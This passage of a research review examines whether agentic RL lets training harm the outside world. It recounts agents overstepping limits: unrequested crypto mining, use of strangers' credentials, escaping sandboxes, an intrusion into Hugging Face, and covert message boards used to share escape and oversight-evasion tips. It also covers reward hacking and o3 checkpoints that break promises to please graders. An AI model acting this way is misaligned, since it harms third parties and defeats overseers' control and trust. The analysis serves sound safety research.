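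The other controlled results have similar limits. Zhang and colleagues' models were about a thousandth the size of a modern large model. The largest model in Yue and colleagues' study had 32 billion weights and received far less RL than a leading company would use. Small experiments are good at revealing mechanisms, such as RL's dependence on skills from pretraining, but they can't establish how much a company gains from months of RL on thousands of kinds of task.

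### Multi-step tool use

Yue and colleagues left open whether RL would teach more if a model could act, see the result and try something else. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, ran the pass@k test on a model with 7 billion weights that could search a small collection of paragraphs. Some questions required two separate searches. Others required a chain, as in finding the nationality of a film's director, where the model has to learn the director's name before it can search for the nationality. One copy of the model trained with RL on 200 questions, and another learned to imitate worked examples for the same 200. Zhai and colleagues then gave each copy 64 attempts per question, with up to five searches in each attempt where the model could search:

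| Test questions (100 of each) | Solved before training | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 81 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that agentic RL expands what a model can do, unlike RL on mathematics. The evidence for this is thin. After RL, the model could solve five chained questions that it couldn't solve before, and could no longer solve one that it had. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On the mathematics questions, which it wasn't trained on, the model gained three and lost three, so changes of this size can happen by chance. The difference between RL and imitation is clearer. Nine chained questions were solvable only after RL and one only after imitation, and a split at least that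 uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

RL also slightly lowered the one-attempt pass rate on chained questions, from 36.3% to 33.5%. Developers use agentic RL to raise that rate, so this experiment may be weak evidence about training at a larger scale. Zhai and colleagues describe the change as "reweighting", in which the model more often uses strategies it already had. The RL-trained model got more correct answers than the base model from search chains of the same length, but it did not benefit from longer chains than the base model did. As with the chess puzzles, a model can solve new tasks by becoming more reliable at steps it could already do.

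The *Composer 2 Technical Report* provides evidence from a much larger model. On tasks that Cursor had kept out of training, both the average score and the best score among K attempts rose throughout RL. Cursor takes this as a sign that RL increased the range of problems the model could solve, but whether that follows depends on K. In the four-problem example, the share solved within four attempts rises from 43% to 73%, although RL adds no problem that the model could not solve before. Cursor's result shows that its RL avoided a trade-off between average and best scores, but telling new ability from greater reliability would require a comparison with many attempts by the model before RL.

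*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examines 83 failed runs by a base model on a set of software tasks. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests it was required to fix, so many of the failures were close to success. After RL, the model solved more tasks, and its median number of steps fell from 150 to 98. RL may have needed only to correct the last few mistakes.

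Some of the skill that agentic tasks require can also come from RL without multi-step action. In *agentless* training, the model writes code within a fixed procedure instead of choosing its own tool calls. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that this training also improved the model's results when it later worked as an agent.

### Learning from recordings of other models

A model can also learn to act by predicting the next token in saved records of another model's actions. Each record contains a task, then each command followed by its output. If a record shows a failed test followed by a command that opens the relevant file, the student model becomes more likely to write that command after a similar failure. No program runs the student's output during this training, so the second premise of the reply holds.

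Alibaba's ROME learned much of its behaviour this way. *Let It Flow* describes two stages of further training by prediction before RL. The first used about 500 billion tokens, mostly software tasks such as finding and repairing bugs. The second used about 300 billion tokens of recordings of stronger models, including Claude and a large Qwen coding model, working in sandboxes such as file systems and simulated shops. The recordings included failures that the stronger models had corrected, so that ROME would learn to recover from errors.

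ROME then trained on about a million selected examples, 70% of them agentic. When a recorded command caused an error, the training program left that turn out of the loss, so the mistake stayed in ROME's context but ROME was not trained to repeat it. RL began only after this training, on about 2,000 tasks. The final model solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test built from real software bugs.

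Recordings also helped during RL. On some hard tasks, every attempt by the model failed, so the ROME team started it near the end of a successful recording, with only a few steps left. Once the model could finish from there, the team moved the starting point earlier. In one example, the model learned to solve the whole task from its first step this way, while ordinary RL, without a successful recording to start from, never solved it in training.

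Imitation can extend a model's abilities further than RL does. In Yue and colleagues' study, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given. But the examples a model imitates have to be varied. When Zhai and colleagues trained a model to imitate only 200 examples, it used about 15 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question, down from 40 before training, and solved fewer of the chained questions.

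Prediction and RL also work better together. Zhang and colleagues found that, with total compute fixed, prediction on somewhat harder problems followed by a little RL gave the best pass@1 on problems just beyond the original pretraining. A larger share of RL helped on problems much further beyond it. Cursor found a similar link in coding when it trained three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on different amounts of code and then gave each the same RL. The copies with a lower loss on Cursor's own code earned higher rewards after RL. Three copies is a small sample, but the result agrees with the chess and mathematics experiments.

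A model can become a capable agent with little acting of its own by training on recordings of another model's actions. But the other model had to act, and any harm it did in its sandbox would still have happened. A developer that trains on recordings of its own earlier models has only moved the actions to a different training run or to a data-collection job.

### How much ability comes from acting

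No experiment has measured how much of a leading model's ability it acquired while acting. The available comparisons involve smaller, open models. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), agentic RL raised a 30-billion-weight Qwen model's score on software problems in several programming languages from about 32% to a peak of 42%. RL therefore accounted for about a quarter of the peak score.

Comparisons between different models suggest a smaller contribution when imitation comes first. *SWE-Master* (2026) lists results on SWE-bench Verified for three agents with 32 billion weights:

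| Model | Training for software tasks | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SA-SWE-32B | RL | 39.4% |
| daVinci-Dev-32B | Further prediction and imitation | 56.1% |
| SWE-Master-32B-RL | Imitation and RL | 61.4% |

These models had different starting points and harnesses, so the gaps between their scores don't cleanly measure the effect of each stage. The scores do show that a model can reach most of the group's best score without agentic RL. They may also overstate ability, because the test's problems are public. Cursor's report notes that OpenAI stopped publishing results on the test after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory.

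Subtracting scores cannot cleanly divide a model's ability between pretraining and RL. In the chess formula, the gain from a given amount of RL grows with the amount of pretraining, so part of that gain is due to both. The division also depends on whether ability is measured by steps or by finished tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and RL raises the model's reliability at each step from 95% to 99%. The chance of finishing the task rises from about 8% to 61%, so RL supplied most of the model's ability to finish the task, even though the model had nearly all of its ability at individual steps before RL.

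The third premise is therefore well supported for knowledge and individual skills, which models learn mainly through prediction, including prediction of other models' recorded actions. The evidence is much weaker for the ability to complete long tasks reliably, which developers use agentic RL to improve.

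## What models have done during training runs

In agentic RL, software carries out what the model writes, so harm during training depends on which actions the model takes and how well the sandbox contains them. Alibaba, OpenAI and Cursor have each described unintended behaviour in their own training runs, from taking shortcuts on coding tasks to using a stranger's login on another company's website.

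### Mining and an outside connection at Alibaba

The ROME team reported the first of these cases in *Let It Flow* in December 2025. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic probed the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large amounts of calculation. The team first suspected a badly configured network rule or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs.

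The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its RL records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular rollouts in which the model was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the model had started the steps that led to the traffic. In the most serious case, the agent connected an Alibaba server to an outside address in a way that lets someone at that address send commands to the server. The team also found that the agent had diverted AI chips from training to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks. The team called the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under RL.

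In response, the team planted security traps in otherwise ordinary tasks, such as a coding task that tempts the agent to change protected system files, and trained ROME on examples that avoided the traps. The model that triggered the alerts was therefore presumably an earlier version than the one Alibaba released. The team also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions.

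### Whether the model was responsible

On LessWrong, the user sfv asked whether ROME had tried to copy itself out of Alibaba's servers, but found the account hard to assess. One commenter doubted that the model had set out to do any of this and suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious package. The commenter pointed out that the outside connection would be almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an attacker looking for computers to mine cryptocurrency on.

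The team's evidence doesn't rule out hidden code in a package the model installed. The model would have run a command to install the package, and the hidden code would have run during the same rollout. The times would therefore match, the logs would show the model starting the step that led to the traffic, and the alerts would recur whenever a task called for that package. The team could settle the question by publishing the commands, but it released neither the logs nor a count of the incidents. In the team's favour, it had read the logs, which the commenter had not, and it described the model as acting "proactively". An attacker who broke in independently of the model is a less likely explanation, because nothing would then link the traffic to particular rollouts.

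Another reader on the same thread thought the model had treated the sandbox as an obstacle to its task and had tried to get more resources. That could explain the outside connection, but it explains the mining less well, since cryptocurrency doesn't help a program pass its tests.

The dispute matters a great deal for judging what the model was trying to do, but much less for the inert-pretraining reply. On either account, a command the model issued during training made Alibaba's servers do unauthorized work and connect to a machine outside the company.

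### OpenAI's training runs of May and June 2026

OpenAI has published a much fuller account in its technical report and a shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June 2026, the company began RL runs for several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the environments, it gave the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. Agents got both through the internal server that supplied their software packages.

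The trouble began with faulty tasks. The spreadsheet task in the run of 8 May was impossible without internet access, but the agent kept working on it for a long time. It eventually tried to make the package server fetch outside material. The attempt failed, but it left a file on the server, which showed that agents could write there. (According to OpenAI, an agent had first done so on 20 April.)

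On 12 May, in a different run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not access. It left a note on the package server asking any other agent with the file to upload it, although it wrote in its chain of thought that a reply was unlikely. From the next day, other agents exploring the server found such notes and began to add their own requests. OpenAI calls the result a message board. The agents could write on it without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all a shared login for installing packages, which also let them store files.

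Another agent in the same training experiment also needed the missing file, and its environment did allow web access. After several searches failed, it guessed that the file might have come from Hugging Face and searched the site using an access token, a kind of password, that belonged to a Hugging Face user and had been exposed on the public internet. The consequences seem to have been minor, but the agent had used a stranger's credentials on another company's service to get a file, much as the AI in Byrnes's thought experiment broke into a website to get a textbook.

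By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. They then posted the method for others. On the same day, agents with web access used six exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a relay there for further requests. OpenAI describes this second activity as an unrelated research workload and does not specify whether it was training or evaluation. The workload includes the earliest confirmed case of the company's agents writing a file to an outside platform.

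An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but agents kept using the board in June. The managers who handled a security incident on the same server in July did not know how significant the board was.

The model that started the board may not be Internal Model 1, OpenAI's name for the model that later broke into Hugging Face. According to a timeline Willison compiled from a talk OpenAI gave in August, training of a "highly persistent" experimental model began on 11 June, a month after the first note. That description matches Internal Model 1. But OpenAI also refers to several training runs that "contributed" to the model, so some of its training may have begun earlier.

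### The July intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when OpenAI was not updating the models' weights. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

On 26 June, agents taking this test gained administrator control of the package server. A security tool raised an alarm the next day, but staff decided the test could continue. The agents' heavy use crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents running Internal Model 1 had found another way to leave messages. From 11 to 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 machines or processes in Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level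 access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

An outside team from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research examined this episode. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes in a summary with the same title that a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part but accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

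The intrusion is therefore not an example of harm during training, but it may show an effect of training. OpenAI had trained the agents behind it while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed, and believes that rewards for such behaviour made them more likely to think of a message board. In *What Happened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the company for patching the server but continuing to train models that had learned while using the board.

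OpenAI's explanation is plausible. The rebuild had erased the old notes, so anything the July agents retained from the first board must have been in their weights. But an agent stuck on an impossible task might also have left a note without any such history, as one did on 12 May.

### Cheating that earned rewards

After the intrusion, OpenAI used AI monitors to review millions of rollouts from past training and evaluation. The monitors read each model's chain of thought, actions and final output. Cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to Internal Model 1. Most of it was simple, such as finding an answer on a public website or in the saved history of a project's code.

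More serious behaviour also increased. Over one of these runs, agents increasingly probed the computer systems around them in ways that went beyond their tasks, such as by searching for hidden files or testing the limits of their tools. OpenAI found this especially common when a tool or internet connection the task required was missing or broken. In the same kind of review, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant over a run, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

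Some of these acts earned rewards. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing its code. It could only send inputs to the original and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw in this setup, obtained the original code and copied it into its answer. In its chain of thought it briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." The copy earned a high score, so training made the behaviour more likely.

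Another agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no function for setting the time. After exploring its environment, the agent gave itself full administrator rights and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward. The result matched the task, but OpenAI had not intended the agent to take over the machine to produce it.

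Faulty tasks are a particular problem because of how RL compares rollouts. GRPO is a simple example, although OpenAI has not said that these runs used it. Suppose a task has no legitimate solution and the model makes eight attempts. If all eight are honest, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. If the model cheats successfully on one attempt, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the cheating rollout has an advantage of about 2.65. Cheating is the only behaviour the update can reinforce on this task. If the task instead works properly and four honest attempts also succeed, the mean is 0.625 and the cheating rollout's advantage is only about 0.77. The update therefore reinforces cheating more than three times as strongly on the broken task.

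Developers try to remove broken tasks. Amazon, for example, checks before training starts that a task's known correct answer passes. But a task that works during the check can still fail later if a server goes down or a network rule changes. OpenAI blames such failures on unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors, which are hard to eliminate in very large runs.

Willison suspected in August that training was key to understanding what went wrong. OpenAI's measurements support this, but they don't isolate the effect of the rewards, and the rise in this behaviour could have other causes. Rollouts may have become longer during training, giving each agent more opportunities to probe. The mix of tasks may have changed, or more tools may have broken. Serious communication also requires other agents, and the message board grew as more agents found it. OpenAI improved its monitors with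 hindsight, which helps them detect such behaviour, but this alone would not produce a rise over the run because OpenAI applied the same monitors to early and late rollouts.

OpenAI also chose these runs because they led to the model behind the intrusion, and its chart of probing covers only part of one run. The results show that such behaviour can grow during RL, but not that it usually does.

### Shortcuts in Composer's training

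The reward hacks that Cursor found in Composer 2.5 were much milder. Cursor had created 25 times as many artificial tasks for this model as for Composer 2. For some of them, an agent removed a feature from a working project, and the model in training had to write it again. The project's existing tests determined the score.

In one case, the model found a cache of results saved by another tool and used it to work out the name and inputs of a deleted function. In another, it translated a compiled program back into readable code to learn how to use some third-party software. Cursor discovered both shortcuts with monitoring agents. As far as Cursor reports, neither case involved anything outside the task's own files.

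A human programmer who had lost some code might reasonably do the same, and an employer might be pleased. The shortcuts were a problem because Cursor wanted the model to practise writing the feature, and the tests could not distinguish a feature the model had worked out from one it had partly recovered. OpenAI similarly notes that users sometimes want its models to find hidden shortcuts. A developer therefore cannot just penalize every unexpected solution.

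Cursor found that these workarounds became more sophisticated as the model improved. This agrees with OpenAI's account of increasingly complex cheating, though Cursor gives examples rather than rates. The difference in seriousness may reflect the environments more than the models, because an agent can only exploit what it can reach, such as a shared server or a forgotten file in the sandbox that reveals an answer.

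### Messages on a German wiki

In September 2026, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had filled DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, with messages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed tasks that required looking things up on the web. They used the wiki to pass answers to one another, and also exchanged ways to get past their sandboxes' restrictions.

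The posts began on 24 May. When a human moderator started deleting them in June, the agents created backup pages. Willison counts about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, when activity peaked. Someone using an address on OpenAI's network visited the wiki on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day, apart from a final burst at the start of July. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents were its own. It had not disclosed the episode because it had treated misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what its developers want) mainly as a research question.

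Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether the agents were in training at the time. Willison raises this as a possibility, and the dates overlap with OpenAI's RL runs. The agents' behaviour also resembles what OpenAI found when it reviewed its training. OpenAI illustrated its finding with a made-up example in which an agent uses a shared web page to post the answer to one test question and ask for the answer to another. The wiki agents did much the same. But evaluations can also include timed questions, so the wiki is only a probable case of training affecting the outside world.

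The harm to the wiki was small, but it affected people who had nothing to do with OpenAI. A moderator had to clean up thousands of pages without knowing where they came from. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had also used the wiki to share tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

### Missing rates and missing checks

One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a model in training cannot affect the outside world. The clearest is probably that of 13 May, when an agent used a Hugging Face user's token, because OpenAI explicitly says this happened in a training experiment and the agent was acting on another company's website. The ROME case supports the same conclusion even if the mining came from a malicious package.

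These cases don't show how often such incidents happen. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many rollouts developers examined and how many incidents they found, in runs chosen without regard to whether something went wrong. None of the three companies has published this. Even a very low rate could matter. If one sandbox in a million were involved in a serious incident, the 3.13 million sandboxes that Amazon created in two weeks of October would have produced about three.

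Silence from other developers is weak evidence that their runs were free of incidents. Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not the team's training records, first exposed the ROME traffic. OpenAI reviewed its training runs closely only after the Hugging Face intrusion. Outsiders discovered the wiki posts from public edit histories, and volunteers began finding other sites that agents had used within hours of the first news report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). These examples suggest that some cases remain undiscovered, but they don't show how many.

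The outside investigation doesn't fill this gap. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the earlier events in training, how the behaviour arose during training, and whether it belonged to a broader pattern. The investigators could not question Internal Model 1, and Greenblatt notes that they did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

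All public information about the May and June training runs comes from OpenAI, including the reports of a rise in probing and of rewards for it. OpenAI's claim that these events happened is credible, because they reflect badly on the company and it had little reason to invent them. Its explanation of why they happened deserves more caution. OpenAI has an interest in attributing the behaviour to reward hacking, a familiar problem that it says it can reduce, and outsiders cannot yet check that explanation against the training records.

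### Whether the models had a wider aim

Some people read these cases as signs that the models were pursuing their own goals. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), for example, connects ROME with "convergent instrumental goals", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals tend to seek the same useful means, such as money, computing power and access to other systems.

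In each training case that OpenAI describes, an agent lacked something its task required, whether a file, an internet connection or a way to set the time on a post, and took an unauthorized route to get it. None of the cases involves an agent seeking access for a purpose unrelated to its task.

Much of the July evidence also fits this explanation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks, but they kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained a flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The investigators also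 found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic grader.

In July, however, some agents did more than pursue their own scores. According to OpenAI, some stopped working on their tasks and gathered credentials and information for the group. Others took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but might help the rest. Many of the agents in these experiments had little to lose, because they had almost used up their budgets or expected the grader to disqualify them anyway. OpenAI had also trained Internal Model 1 to collaborate with other agents, and this behaviour may have carried over to a setting where the company did not want it. Neither explanation requires the agents to have had a lasting goal, but "the agent was trying to complete its task" does not fully describe what they did.

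Agents with the same weights also behaved differently. Some read the board, described the attack as clearly unethical in their chains of thought and left. One agent objected to an unauthorized step against Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". These refusals and reversals look more like the result of conflicting habits, with the outcome depending on what each agent had just read. They would be surprising if all the copies had shared a settled aim of gaining power.

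In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport likewise argues that the actual explanation for the "swarm" is relatively mundane. His view usefully corrects descriptions of the agents as a conspiracy or a civilization, but it has little bearing on the danger, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion however the agents' motives are best described.

The ROME mining would be the strongest evidence that a model had an aim beyond its task, since the mining did not help with the task, but it is also the case where the model's responsibility is least certain. Even if the model started the mining deliberately, the team identified no goal that the money would have served, so calling the behaviour "instrumental" does not explain what it was for.

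Incident reports are a poor way to tell whether an agent was trying to complete its task or to get a high score. Both aims usually lead to the same actions, and a chain of thought may not include everything that influenced a decision. To tell them apart, researchers have to run controlled experiments in which the user asks for one thing and the grader rewards another.

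## Whether training by action changes what models are inclined to do

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, have run experiments of this kind on checkpoints of o3. The results are relevant to the fourth premise of the inert-pretraining reply, that pretraining does not train a model to pursue goals. Even if the premise is true, it may offer little reassurance, because RL might train a model to pursue goals after pretraining.

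Rewarding the right behaviour in training can still teach a model the wrong goal. In one well-known experiment, an RL agent in a video game earned rewards for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, but this became clear only when the coin was moved. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies reward-seeking, a similar substitution in language models, in which a model learns to do whatever its grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want.

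The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model may hack out of habit, for example by always adding a line that skips difficult tests, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

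One way to test this is to describe a grader in the prompt that conflicts with the user's request and see which the model follows. In one case, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Such tests are unreliable because a capable model may recognize them. GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

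Højmark and colleagues therefore put the information into the model's weights. They used a language model to write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a fictional world where OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to one style of code. A similar number described another party, such as the users, as preferring the opposite style. The team then trained a checkpoint on both sets by next-token prediction. The documents never described how an AI responded to these preferences, so the model had no example to imitate.

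A second copy of the checkpoint trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. If f is one of the two styles, then

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the users prefer the opposite) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite and the users prefer f)

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The second party is necessary because models otherwise assume everyone agrees. In an early trial with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

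To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, a change in the gap during training is better evidence than the size of the gap at any one time.

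### Later checkpoints of o3

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 RL run that trained for capability and included no safety training. They tested three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, with every pair drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They ran each combination twice, swapping the two parties' preferences, which took 36 copies of each checkpoint.

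Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The team also found that neither better absorption of the documents nor more frequent recall due to longer reasoning explained the rise.

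The increase was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on a set of programming exercises that the model solved as an agent. The evidence is therefore weaker for the tasks that most resemble a coding agent's ordinary work. One possible reason is that the models recalled the documents less often in some settings.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed this. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per condition:

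| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high in the first condition as in the second, compared with only about twice as high for the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

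The late checkpoint broke promises at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do this. By default, it behaved as if the grader rewarded finished tasks, a sensible guess for a model trained on code that has to pass tests. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, but reasoned that the grader would run the tests anyway, and made the promise while planning to break it.

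Both next-token prediction and RL contributed to this result. The model learned about its grader through prediction, and this information changed its behaviour even though it took no actions while learning it. How strongly it responded depended on how much RL it had already had, so RL can make the model more inclined to act on what it has learned about its grader.

The o3 that OpenAI released had safety training that these checkpoints lacked. The experiment shows what the checkpoints do when they hold certain false beliefs, but it doesn't measure how often such conflicts arise in normal use. Comparing checkpoints from a single run also can't show which tasks caused the change. Reasoning RL uses graders too, so a model might learn to follow them without using a tool.

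Højmark and colleagues summarize related signs that Anthropic has found in its own models. In about 5% of sampled RL episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. These findings concern awareness of graders, which a model needs in order to seek reward but could also have without seeking it.

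### What reward hacking teaches

A model that has learned to cheat on some tasks might cheat only on those tasks, or it might become more inclined to follow graders in general. Højmark and colleagues tested this on two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. On one coding style, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently judged that the Kimi model learned hacking less thoroughly, so the size of the effect may depend on how well the training worked.

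In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the wider effects of reward hacking, using RL environments from the company's production training. Højmark and colleagues cite this study as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. The proposed reason is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task. For instance, when OpenAI's agent copied the code of a library it was supposed to recreate, the reward reinforced both the copying and the disregard for the task's requirements.

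One countermeasure, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions instead of the reward by telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this task. The model may still learn the exploit, but using it no longer goes against its instructions. Several groups, including MacDiarmid and colleagues, have studied this method. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy because later work found that it can still produce undesirable behaviour in new situations.

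### Following a grader and seeking power

The o3 results are evidence of goal pursuit in a modest sense. When the description of what earns a high score changes, the model changes its actions to match, even when that means breaking a promise. A fixed habit would not change like this. The fourth premise may therefore hold for pretraining, but it doesn't hold for all of training once RL is included.

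However, approval for the current task is a much narrower goal than power. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern in a model's processing that favours actions the model expects to lead to a certain result. A model can have many such motivations without a coherent long-term goal. For example, a model that breaks a promise in order to pass a coding test may have no goal that lasts beyond the test.

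Højmark and colleagues' measure also cannot distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake from one that does so to protect another aim, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Both follow the grader when one is present. They would differ once no grader could affect them, because the second model would then have no reason to keep behaving well. The second model is more worrying, but a large grader gap is not evidence that it exists.

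Reward-seeking is also not an inevitable result of RL. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of motivations that would do well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason is that inoculation prompting can let a model with the intended motivations earn nearly as much reward as a model with one of these.

### How a habit spreads without being rewarded

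A grader that scores only finished code never rewards a tendency to think about graders, but RL can still make that tendency more common. Researchers have borrowed an explanation from evolutionary biology, where a trait can spread because it occurs alongside another trait that helps survival. The Price equation expresses this as a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Applied to RL, it gives

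change in the average of T ∝ Cov(T, A)

T is 1 if a rollout has the trait and 0 if not, and A is the rollout's advantage.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. In four of them it looks for the grading script before writing any code, and three of those pass. Only one of the other four passes. The mean score and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each passing attempt an advantage of 1 and each failing attempt an advantage of −1. The covariance between looking for the script and the advantage is (3 − 1)/8, or 0.25. Because this is positive, training makes looking for the script more common, even though the grader never checked for it.

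Applying the same formula to the score itself gives 0.5, so at first the habit spreads half as fast as the pass rate rises. If training continues until only the passing kinds of rollout remain, in their original proportions, the model will look for the script in three out of four attempts. Every attempt then passes, so GRPO does nothing to remove the habit. The calculation is the same whether looking for the script helped the model pass or was only correlated with good work.

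*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this in a very small system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. Traits that correlated positively with the reward became more common under GRPO, even though the reward function did not score them, and traits that correlated negatively became rarer.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a full language model. Its developers predicted how behaviours would change during RL from how common each was beforehand and how much advantage the reward function gave it. Across 318 runs, predicted and actual gains in the parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79. The developers used such predictions to reduce unwanted habits like unnecessary formatting. These habits are far simpler than deception, but the result shows that developers can sometimes anticipate what RL will reinforce and change the reward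 in time.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one of these, since every RL environment has some way of scoring.

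A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model can pass a task either with a shortcut that works in only one environment or by working out what the grader rewards, which works in all of them. Both succeed equally often when the model tries them. For every 1,000 failing attempts before training, 10 use the local shortcut and 1 uses the general strategy. The developer can afford enough training to double a strategy's frequency ten times, relative to failing attempts, if all the training reinforces it. Training in any environment reinforces the general strategy, but each shortcut benefits only from its own environment's share. The frequencies after training, on the same scale, are:

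| Number of environments | Local shortcut in each environment | General strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,240 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 320 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 |

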